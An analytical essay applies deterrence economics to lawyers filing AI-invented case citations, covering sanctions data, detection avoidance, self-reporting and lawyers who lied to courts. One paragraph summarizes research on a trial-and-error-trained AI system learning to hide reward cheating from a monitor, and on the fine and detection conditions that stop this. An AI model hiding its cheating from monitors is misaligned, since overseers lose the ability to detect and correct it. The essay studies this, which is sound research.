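Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that if there are too few police to deter speeding everywhere, it can be better to tell drivers which roads the police will patrol, since drivers on those roads will slow down. If there are enough police to deter everyone, keeping their location secret is better, because all drivers have to behave as if they might meet police. Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that it can be efficient to police one group intensively even if it is no different from the others. They studied announced speed checks by Belgian police.

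A crackdown is selective enforcement, but it can be defensible if a lottery chooses the target, the crackdown is announced in advance and the target changes regularly. The existing pattern of detection is also uneven, but with less of the benefit. Lawyers may check their work more carefully against a large firm that will look up every case than against an opponent without a lawyer. If so, deterrence is weakest when the other side is least able to protect itself.

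The argument depends on limited capacity to check briefs. If software can easily check every brief for cases that do not exist, there is no reason to check only some. Crackdowns would then make more sense for errors that still take a human reader to find, such as citing a real case for something it does not hold.

### When larger fines lead to more hiding

Becker's basic calculation treats the chance of being caught as something the authorities control, but offenders can often lower it. Suppose that hiding costs *c* and reduces the chance of being caught from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Without hiding, the expected penalty is *p*₀ × *f*. With hiding, the total expected cost is *c* + *p*₁ × *f*. Hiding pays when

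(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *f* > *c*

Raising the fine makes the left side larger and leaves the right side unchanged, so a large enough fine makes even expensive hiding worthwhile.

In the example, a lawyer could spend $100 of time rewriting an AI draft so that an opponent won't suspect a machine wrote it. Suppose this cuts the chance that anyone catches a fake from 5% to 1%. The chance of a penalty for an unchecked brief then falls from 1% to 0.2%. The total cost of being caught, including lost business, determines which option is cheapest.

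| Total cost of being caught | File unchecked | File unchecked and hide | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $110 | $450 | File unchecked |
| $25,000 | $250 | $150 | $450 | Hide |
| $45,000 | $450 | $190 | $450 | Hide |
| $200,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $450 | Check |

Hiding errors is a lawyer's cheapest option whenever being caught costs between $12,500 and $175,000. A calculating lawyer would therefore hide them when facing either the $45,000 penalty, which had seemed large enough to make checking worthwhile, or the $5,000 fine with $20,000 of lost business. Better detection avoids this problem if it also works on hidden errors. If courts caught half of all fakes, however well disguised, a $5,000 fine would be enough to make checking the cheapest option.

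Arun Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the largest possible fine is no longer the best policy once offenders can spend money on avoiding detection. Chris Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) argued that legal scholars had neglected the problem, and that punishing avoidance may only encourage people to hide the avoidance too. Extra punishment for hiding a mistake can still work if courts can recognize the hiding. With $25,000 at stake, the lawyer in the example would stop hiding if those caught doing it lost $75,000 instead. This supports punishing lies to the court much more heavily than the original mistake, as Castel did in *Mata*, but the heavier punishment has no effect on lawyers who expect never to be questioned.

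The table probably overstates how many lawyers would hide an error, because most have reasons other than money for not deceiving a court. A lawyer who does not suspect that a citation is fake also has no reason to disguise it.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, November 2026) derives much the same condition for an AI system that learns by trial and error and can earn its reward by cheating. A monitor catches some of the cheating and takes the reward away. The system learns to prefer hidden to open cheating when the lower chance of detection is worth more than what the system gives up by hiding. An additional fine for detected cheating increases the advantage of hiding. The fine can eliminate hidden cheating only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work, and in one example the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward.

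Hochberg predicts that hiding will occur mostly on tasks the system is not confident it can do honestly. The equivalent for a lawyer might be a brief due tomorrow at a firm with no proper legal database. One remedy Hochberg considers is to remove the reward for cheating altogether. Another is to reward the system for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task. A judge who readily grants more time to lawyers who ask does something similar to the second.

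Lawyers may also hide their use of AI, even though using it is usually permitted. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models online platforms that require creators to label AI-made content. Audiences value labelled work less, so creators weigh that loss against the risk of a penalty for leaving the label off. In the model, the labelling rule benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make, and it always reduces creators' total earnings.

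Lawyers who disclose AI use face a similar loss if judges then read their briefs more sceptically or clients ask for a discount. If disclosure costs a lawyer $200 and the court detects 2% of those who stay silent, the penalty for silence has to exceed $10,000 before disclosure is cheaper. A smaller penalty leaves honest lawyers worse off, on average, than those who stay silent. Wu and colleagues find that as AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to partial screening, and eventually to none.

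### Reporting one's own mistake

Suppose a lawyer in the original example, with no lost business at stake, discovers after filing that a brief contains a fake case nobody else has noticed. Staying silent carries a 5% chance of a $5,000 fine, an expected cost of $250. Reporting the error is cheaper only if the penalty for doing so is below $250, a discount of more than 95% from the $5,000 fine.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the general theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), showing that a court can offer this discount without weakening deterrence. If every lawyer who filed a fake discovered and reported it for a penalty of just under $250, the expected penalty for not checking would be 20% of that, or nearly $50, as before. The court would learn of every fake without searching, and no lawyer would risk a large fine.

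A penalty well below $250 would bring in more reports, but it would also make it cheaper to file without checking. That danger is limited because a lawyer who wants to find errors after filing still has to spend the $450. A full amnesty would mainly give honest lawyers more time.

Reputation makes reporting much less attractive. If a lawyer has a 5% chance of being caught, and getting caught means a $5,000 fine and $20,000 in lost business, staying silent has an expected cost of 5% of $25,000, or $1,250. The lawyer should be willing to pay up to that amount to correct the record quietly. But if the correction leads to a published order that costs the lawyer as little as $2,000 in business, it is better to say nothing, even if the court waives the entire fine.

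Timing matters for the same reason. Once the opponent has told the judge that a case cannot be found, detection is nearly certain, and almost any discount makes confession worthwhile. A modest discount will therefore attract confessions only from people the court was about to catch anyway. A court that wants early reports should offer a much larger discount before anyone has raised the problem than after.

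The safe harbor in Rule 11 does nearly the reverse, because it lets a lawyer avoid any penalty after the opponent has found the error. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who withdraws fake citations within the 21 days allowed, suffers no penalty, and files another brief with fake cases. The expected penalty for errors that come to light this way is zero, though the safe harbor removes the fakes from the case sooner than a contested motion would.

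### Unfairness and defiance

On the original numbers, a lawyer who cared only about money would never check a citation. Yet many lawyers surely do, because they want to win, feel they owe it to their clients, or think a lawyer should. Checking costs $450 per brief and the expected fine is $50, so these motives would have to be worth at least $400 per brief. If the way courts punish people reduced the value a lawyer places on following the rules by $60 per brief, that would more than cancel the effect of the fine.

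Sherman argued in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) that people may offend more after a penalty if they consider it unfair, feel little connection to whoever imposed it, and refuse to feel ashamed. He thought those with strong ties to their community were more likely to feel shame and comply. He drew on experiments in which police arrested some domestic violence suspects and not others. Arrest tended to reduce later violence by suspects with jobs, but in some cities it increased violence by those without.

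Drawing on interviews with Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people were more likely to obey the law if they considered the authorities legitimate. Whether they did depended heavily on how fairly police and courts had treated them. Nagin also warns that punishment may increase later offending. His review with colleagues found that prison either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with sentences served outside prison. This result may not apply to fines, which are much milder.

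Most lawyers have the ties that Sherman thought prevent defiance, because they need their profession's good opinion. A solo practitioner who believes that a large firm would have escaped punishment for the same mistake may feel those ties less. Litigants who represent themselves do not have them. The two lawyers in *Whiting* who called the Sixth Circuit's order void look defiant, but they may have thought that was their best legal argument.

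Perceived unfairness can also weaken the case for making examples of a few people. In Becker's arithmetic, a 1% chance of a $225,000 fine deters as well as a 5% chance of a $45,000 fine and costs less to enforce. But rarer, larger penalties are easier to see as arbitrary, both for the person fined and for colleagues who know how common the mistake is. Those lawyers may conclude that the person fined was unlucky rather than careless.

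## Have the sanctions reduced fake citations?

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison guessed that news of *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later Willison (2025) called that guess naive. By then Charlotin's database of AI errors in court had reached 116 cases, 20 of them from that month. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 in November 2026. The number of new cases, though, has been falling since the spring.

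### What the database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on the problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them. Besides confirmed cases, he includes decisions in which the court only implied that AI had made something up, and some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, he calls including this last group "a judgment call". Many entries involve no penalty. Of the 50 latest decisions in the version he published in late January 2026, 20 ended in only a warning and five ordered someone to pay money.

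In Vaquill's recount of the American entries in the database's downloadable file, decisions involving a lawyer numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10. Worldwide, *Commit or Abstain?* reported 2,203 matters in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for Britain. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries in October 2026, though some are only suspected or disputed (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

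The trend reversed during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200.

Some of this decline will probably disappear as late cases come in. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database on December 29, 2025. The November 2026 figures imply that it now holds 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin found about a quarter of them after the year ended. If he is still missing a fifth of the third quarter's cases, that quarter was no better than the first.

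He has also been adding cases more slowly, whatever their date. He added about five a day between mid-May and October 10, and about 3.4 a day from then until Robert's article. Unless he has been searching less, the decline is probably real, but smaller than it appears in the quarterly figures.

Each entry is dated by the decision, not the brief. If Ramirez's seven-month wait for a fine was typical, many of the decisions from mid-2026 concern briefs from 2025. Whatever started the decline had probably begun by the winter, so the six-figure sanctions of March 2026 came too late to explain much of it.

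### More cases without more carelessness

The count could have risen before 2026 without any lawyer becoming more careless, partly because far more lawyers used AI and each could use it for more filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits filed this year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection.

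More people were also looking for fake citations. In 2023, an opponent who couldn't find a cited case might have blamed a typing error, but by 2025 opponents had read about chatbots and could suspect one. Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week in the database's first six months, which must have brought in referrals. He also had to find the 2023 and 2024 cases after the fact, so he may have missed more of them.

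Fourth, judges may have become more willing to write about fake citations. The database includes only decisions that do more than mention AI in passing. A judge who would once have ignored a cited case that could not be found may now explain the problem at length to warn others.

The same doubts apply to the decline. Judges who are tired of the subject may write about it less, and lawyers may be making errors that are harder to catch. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *Commit or Abstain?* found that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

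### What better tools would do on their own

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and says he was wrong.

Liu and colleagues still have the best measurements of how often a chatbot invents legal citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations, all from documents like those in which courts had found fakes. The share of fakes fell from about 25% in early versions of ChatGPT to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be chance. These figures are minimums, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fake only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference.

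One fake citation can get a lawyer into trouble, so the number of citations in a brief matters as much as the rate of fakes. If each citation is equally likely to be fake, independently of the others, the chance that an unchecked brief contains at least one fake is as follows.

| Share of citations that are fake | Brief with 10 citations | Brief with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (early versions) | 94% | 99.7% |
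| 1.23% (best mid-2024 version) | 12% | 22% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% |

Real errors probably cluster in briefs on obscure points, which would lower these chances. But the table shows that the number of bad briefs can change severalfold even when lawyers are just as careless as before.

Newer versions also put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases. Other courts had cited the typical case named by the early versions more than 500 times, but that figure fell to as low as 105 for the 2024 versions. A lawyer is likely to recognize a landmark case and notice an error, but has to look up an obscure one.

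Liu and colleagues conclude that neither better models nor sanctions have corrected the problem. Their evidence is good for models up to late 2025 but weaker for sanctions. Their chart of court filings shows a running total, and their data probably end before the decline of 2026, since they had found only about 1,000 filings.

### A rate per AI-using lawyer

Dividing the number of decisions by the number of lawyers who use AI is a crude way to adjust for adoption. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. In the surveys, the share using AI was 30% in 2024 (ABA), 54% around the start of 2025 (Law360 Pulse) and 83% in mid-2026 (Bloomberg Law). There were 361 decisions up to October 10, and at that rate there would be about 466 over a full year.

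| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decisions involving a lawyer | 14 | 207 | 466 (projected) |
| Lawyers using AI | 390,000 | 702,000 | 1,079,000 |
| Decisions per 100,000 AI-using lawyers | 3.6 | 29 | 43 |
| Same, if AI-assisted filings per user doubled every year | 3.6 | 15 | 11 |
| Same, if the share of fakes that reach the database also doubled every year | 3.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Growth in the number of users explains only a small part of the increase, since the rate per user still rose about twelvefold in two years. But the trend changes under the assumptions in the last two rows. If lawyers doubled their AI-assisted filings each year, the rate per filing peaked in 2025. If fakes also became twice as likely to end up in the database each year, the 2026 rate is lower than the 2024 rate, which would be consistent with sanctions deterring fake citations. Both doublings are guesses,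 though neither seems far-fetched for a period when lawyers went from trying AI to using it every week.

The number of users is also uncertain, but any plausible error in it would matter less than the missing data on filings and detection.

The problem looks much smaller when measured against all lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to lawyers and has an interest in a reassuring number. Many court cases end without a brief that cites precedent, and the 955 are only the cases somebody caught. The figure helps estimate how often a lawsuit produces a documented AI hallucination, but it cannot show how often an unchecked AI draft contains a fake citation.

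### Lawyers who are caught twice

Specific deterrence should be easier to study, since it concerns a few hundred known people. In Pfefferkorn's 2025 sample for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, five lawyers accounted for 12 of the 114 cases. If each of the other cases involved a different lawyer, about 5% of the lawyers were repeat offenders.

That figure is a poor measure of whether penalties work, because a repeat offense is evidence against deterrence only if it came after the penalty. Ramirez filed three defective briefs and the former Gordon Rees lawyer filed two, all before a judge had sanctioned either of them.

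A low repeat rate would not prove much either. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of unchecked briefs contain a fake and courts catch 5% of those. A lawyer who learns nothing from a fine and files 20 more unchecked briefs in the next year has an 18% chance of being caught again. If courts catch only 1%, the chance is 4%. Most of Pfefferkorn's cases date from 2025, so many of the lawyers had only a few months to reoffend before her sample ended that October. If detection was rare, one would expect a repeat rate of roughly 5% even if the penalties had changed nothing.

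*Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado defamation suit against Mike Lindell, the founder of the bedding company MyPillow, is a clearer test. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* describes two rounds of sanctions in the case. In July 2025 the judge fined Lindell's lead lawyer and his firm $3,000, and his co-counsel another $3,000, over a filing with nearly 30 defective citations. In May 2026 the same judge fined the lead lawyer and his firm another $5,000 because a later brief had attributed a trial court's decision to a federal appeals court. The judge noted that the lawyer had already been sanctioned for "this exact type of error" and doubted that the new one was purely human.

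The first fine did not make him careful enough, but mislabelling one real case was a much smaller failure than filing nearly 30 bad citations, including some to cases that did not exist. He may have started checking whether cases existed without reading them closely. By then the judge was also unlikely to overlook errors in his filings, so his second mistake was far more likely to be caught than another lawyer's first.

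Some people keep citing fake cases even after being directly challenged. The Oregon plaintiffs cited four more within 12 hours of a court order about the first ones, though the order gave them good reason to check the new citations. They may have asked the same tool again.

### Ignorance or calculation

Fines deter only lawyers who know that AI can make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they had not known this, or had thought of AI as a legal database like Westlaw. Walker, the Louisiana lawyer, was still giving this explanation in early 2026.

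Courts often treat bad faith more harshly than ignorance, so a lawyer in trouble has a reason to claim ignorance. That claim has become less believable as news of fake citations has spread. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers said they hadn't checked carefully because they lacked time, which sounds more like knowingly taking a risk than ignorance.

Many lawyers probably fall somewhere in between. They know that chatbots invent cases but think that their own tool doesn't, or that they would notice. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries. Of those, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a related model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Someone who pays for a specialist tool may think the warnings don't apply to it.

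These explanations call for different remedies. If most offenders don't know that AI tools invent citations, a published sanction works mainly as a warning, and a $2,000 fine in a widely read order does as much good as a $20,000 one. If most know the risk and hope not to be caught, the size of the fine and the chance of being caught both matter. If most trust their own tool too much, they need to see it fail, perhaps by testing it on questions whose answers they know.

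The number of decisions rose fastest in 2025, two years after *Mata* made headlines, which suggests that ignorance of the risk does not fully explain the fake citations. But large numbers of lawyers were using these tools for the first time that year, and they may not have paid attention to the earlier stories.

### Why judges think fines are failing

Dinsmore and Manasco concluded that modest penalties do not work, and the Sixth Circuit likewise wrote in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

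Judges cannot easily tell whether the sanctions have reduced fake citations, because they see only the lawyers whom earlier fines failed to deter. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started looking up every case never appears before a judge for fake citations. Even if the fines had stopped nine out of ten would-be offenders, judges would still see some of the rest.

About three in four American lawyers whose fake citations a court discussed have no recorded payment against them. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar figure of more than $1 in 158. The median was $3,000, and the figures include awards of the other side's costs. Charlotin's file lists a professional sanction in only 116 entries. The judges may be right that small fines are too weak, but the record is also consistent with fines being too rare.

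Judges on the same court can disagree about whether to sanction a lawyer for fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer filed phantom quotations and false citations, and the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented, saying sanctions like those in the court's other recent AI cases would be appropriate. Leniency may have been right for that lawyer, but other lawyers who read the opinion learned that this court sometimes imposes no sanction.

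### Evidence from mills and factories

Researchers know more about deterrence in pollution and workplace safety than with fake citations, because they can measure the harm separately from the punishment. American mills have to report what they discharge into rivers, and injured workers claim compensation, whether or not an inspector visits. For fake citations, almost the only measure is the number of people caught.

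Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine showed that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

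This supports the judges' belief in general deterrence, but a mill deals repeatedly with the same state regulator. A lawyer may appear before dozens of judges and can infer little from one judge's fine about what the others would do. The result on non-monetary penalties is also a reason for caution about relying on admonishments, though a public reprimand probably hurts a lawyer more than a warning letter hurts a mill.

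Inspections can reduce harm without large fines. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. In court, by contrast, hardly any judges check briefs at random.

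Publicity can also improve compliance. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied the federal workplace safety agency's press releases about penalties above a certain size. A single release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Johnson thinks employers feared their own workers' reaction. Lawyers could similarly fear the reaction of clients who hear about a sanction, and a judge can name the lawyer in a published order at no extra cost.

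More frequent enforcement does not always deter violations, however. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian regulator that increased inspections at randomly chosen factories. Those factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for violations, but they did not pollute significantly less. The regulator was no more likely to find the worst polluters or to impose costly penalties. Courts that write many opinions about fake citations but mostly give warnings may get a similar result.

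### A study that could settle the question

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, which found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Because this is a rate per paper, growth in the number of papers does not explain the roughly tenfold increase.

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were hallucinated in 2025. Comparing references from before and after chatbots spread helps separate AI inventions from ordinary citation errors. Fake references also rose in science, where public fines are practically unknown, which hints that the tools and their spread account for much of the trend in law.

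The same method would work on briefs. Researchers would draw a random sample from a court's files, run every citation through a checker, and verify the suspected fakes by hand. They would find fakes nobody had noticed as well as those that led to sanctions. Briefs from before 2022 would be the baseline, since lawyers made citation errors before AI. Liu and colleagues' checker found several such errors in old briefs to state supreme courts.

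To test deterrence, researchers need courts that changed their penalties while others did not. The Oregon Court of Appeals, which adopted a fixed sum per fake citation in 2025, is a good candidate. Researchers would compare the share of briefs with a fake citation before and after the change, then subtract the change over the same period in similar courts that still decide case by case. This removes the effect of better tools and national news, as long as they affected all the courts alike.

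The study would have to be large, but it could be done. Suppose 2% of briefs contain a nonexistent case and fixed penalties cut that to 1%, while the comparison courts stay at 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 5,400 briefs from each type of court in each period, or roughly 21,500 in all. If the rates were a tenth as high, they would need about ten times as many briefs. Software already does well at checking whether a cited case exists.

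One weakness of the design is that a court may adopt fixed penalties just after a run of bad cases, when the number of fake citations would have fallen anyway. Lawyers also work in more than one court and read about Oregon elsewhere, so the penalties would affect the comparison courts too and look less effective than they are. A reader would have to check a subsample for real cases cited for the wrong point, in case lawyers had only replaced one kind of error with another. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether to tell the courts about every fake they found, since a judge might be about to rely on one.

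Many courts assign cases to judges by lottery, which creates something close to an experiment on specific deterrence, meaning whether a sanction deters the lawyer who receives it. A lawyer with a fake citation may draw a judge who usually fines or one who usually warns. Researchers could compare the two groups by checking all their later briefs, instead of waiting for someone to be caught again. With 20 later briefs for each of the 587 American entries, they would have under 12,000 to check. If the lawyers who drew strict judges filed no fewer fakes afterwards, fines would be doing little to deter the lawyers who pay them.

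Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) says that Oliver Roberts wants courts to report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office. That would produce a more complete list than any volunteer could compile and show how penalties differ between courts. It would still leave out fake citations that nobody caught, so it could not show whether the penalties are working.

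## Do sanctions teach people to hide their use of AI?

Judges wrote fewer decisions about fake citations as 2026 went on, but lawyers may be hiding their mistakes better rather than making fewer. Some people keep quiet about using AI, which is usually lawful. Others find an error in their own work and say nothing, or lie about its cause when a judge asks. Court opinions are good evidence of the lies, but the silence is easier to study through surveys. Fear of punishment could explain either, but people also keep quiet because colleagues would think less of them, or because they see no duty to tell anyone.

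### What candor would have earned

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer named Heather Hersh $2,500 after finding 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief she had signed. The brief challenged a trial judge's sanction ordering her firm and her colleague Shawn Jaffer to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for suing two companies without a minimal investigation. The appeals judges set that sanction aside.

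Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, reviews Hersh's explanations for the false quotations in her brief. Hersh first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe this and sent her a list of questions. She then named several legal websites. The judges read the free online summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the false quotations. Two of the sources she named were generative AI products. She admitted to using AI only when the judges asked directly, and said it had merely helped her organize arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, and that she had probably used it to answer their questions too. Elrod wrote that the sanction would likely have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

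In June 2025, a Texas magistrate judge had already sanctioned Hersh for recklessness in another case. He imposed no fine and wrote that he trusted she had learned the importance of diligence and candor. She filed the defective brief about three months later. The mild sanction evidently did not make her candid, but one lawyer's history is not enough to tell whether it made her less candid.

The lawyers in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) had a better chance to be honest, because one of them apparently found the fake cases before anyone else. Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds represented three asylum seekers before the court, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states. Their firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist. The government's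 lawyers did not point this out, and both sides asked the court to decide without a hearing.

After the judges refused, Sethi filed a motion that called the two cases typographical errors. He replaced "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland*, and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The new cases were real but did not support his points. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible. Both lawyers later accepted that AI was probably the source. They said they had sincerely believed the citations were typing errors because their firm banned AI. The judges inferred that the lawyers had known better and had chosen the replacements to cover up the real cause. Even after the judges threatened to disbar him from their court, Sethi called two fake citations in another case "errors" and replaced them with real ones.

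The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. For the next two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used generative AI. The judges stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. They wrote that lesser sanctions "may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed it and apologized in their first correction.

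### Leniency for people already caught

Other courts seem to reward candor too. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Serious consequences, such as fines, disqualification or suspension, were substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame or made new errors after someone had alerted them, and markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem. But when the error was highly material to the case, nearly every lawyer suffered serious consequences.

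Feldman's review could cover only the lies that failed, because a lawyer whose false explanation is believed is not recorded in the database as a liar and may not appear in it at all. The review therefore does not show that lying never helps. Lawyers who admit their mistakes quickly may also have made smaller ones. On the other hand, some judges probably accept a quick apology without writing an opinion, which would make honesty look less rewarding than it is.

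In *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica, Belanger (2025) examined 23 sanctioned lawyers. The most common excuse was that the lawyer had not known the draft came from AI, usually because a subordinate had written it. A New York lawyer admitted using Microsoft's Copilot, then blamed hackers, then returned to his first account after lunch. A Louisiana lawyer blamed a Westlaw AI product until the judge demanded the research history. A suspended lawyer turned out to have done the research. Both the New York and Louisiana lawyers had to pay $1,000, the typical fine among the 23, and the New York judge also referred the lawyer to a disciplinary committee.

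When fines are this small, a lawyer saves little money by being honest. An Iowa lawyer who admitted using AI only after a court demanded an explanation could choose between paying $150 and attending two hours of ethics training. Honesty matters more when a judge is considering a suspension or a referral, as in *LNU*.

Most of these rewards go to people who have already been caught. In *Lichfield v. Kubler*, a July 2026 decision by the federal appeals court in Denver, lawyers corrected their brief the day after judges questioned them about it at a hearing. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* quotes the judges' complaint that it should not have taken questioning to get the correction. A prompt correction can be enough to avoid a penalty. A California magistrate judge declined to sanction a lawyer over an alleged fake citation because she had promptly corrected her brief, according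 to Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). The judge did sanction her for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

A lawyer who finds an error that nobody else has noticed has much less reason to report it, because when detection is unlikely, only a very large reduction in the penalty makes reporting worthwhile. The Ninth Circuit judges did not promise such a reduction and said only that lesser sanctions might have been appropriate.

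A lawyer who knows of a fake and stays silent also breaks the duty of candor. But a judge who finds the fake later often cannot tell whether the lawyer knew. The Fifth Circuit judges had no reason to doubt Hersh's statement that she learned of her errors from their order.

The Ninth Circuit also made it more burdensome to correct an invented citation. A lawyer who finds one must now immediately tell the court and the opponent that the case does not exist and explain how it got into the brief. This rule makes sense because a quiet replacement leaves judges believing that the original citation was real. But some lawyers who would have quietly replaced a fake may now leave it in. Judges could reduce that risk by saying that a lawyer who reports an error unprompted will normally face no penalty.

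### What employees admit

Outside the courts, few people have been penalized for misusing AI, yet many say they hide their use of it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Of the workers, 57% said they had avoided revealing their AI use or had presented AI output as their own, though some had done so only rarely. About four in ten reported doing each of these things at least sometimes.

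The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, though the university researchers ran it independently. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits if employers worry about how their staff use it.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees about breaches of company rules, such as uploading sensitive company information to a public chatbot. These were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), less common where a policy guided its use (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). This doesn't show that bans double misuse, because one question asked whether people had broken company policy on AI, which is hard to do where no policy exists. Employers may also have imposed bans after discovering a problem, and only 6% of employees reported a ban.

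In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees at large companies in 14 countries, 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved AI tools (Lichtenberg, 2026, *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, Fortune). Yet 62% of the executives also thought people overstate the risk of unapproved AI compared with the risk of not using AI at all. Only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved.

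WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, ran that survey for its annual report. It sells software that helps employees use other software, so it has an interest in finding that workers need more guidance. The survey's 78% figure is easy to confuse with one from an earlier WalkMe survey, in which 78% of 1,000 American workers who use AI had used tools their employer had not approved (SAP, 2025).

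If only about a fifth of workers had received a warning, punishment is unlikely to be the main reason more than half had hidden their AI use. The comparison is rough, because the surveys covered different people more than a year apart. Some workers may also fear a penalty that nobody has yet imposed.

Atlassian, which sells workplace software, got more reassuring results when it surveyed 1,006 American office workers in spring 2026. Of these, 94% used AI, and nearly 80% said they were entirely open about it with managers and peers. Both this and the 57% can be true, since someone who is usually open may still have hidden AI use once or twice. Attitudes may also have relaxed since Gillespie's survey.

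### The price of saying so

Experiments show that people who disclose AI use are judged less favorably even when nobody punishes them. Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to rate a hypothetical colleague who had written an email summarizing a business proposal. Everyone saw the same email, but some also saw a note saying that the colleague had used AI. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. When the note said that AI had saved the writer time, 43% would recommend the colleague, compared with 51% when it said that AI had helped the team and the client. Both shares were well below the share among people who saw no note.

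In workplaces that celebrated AI use, evaluators hardly judged people lazier for disclosing that they had used it. Atlassian did not randomly assign people to those workplaces, though, so the culture may not be the cause. Technology companies, for example, may both celebrate AI and employ people who already like it.

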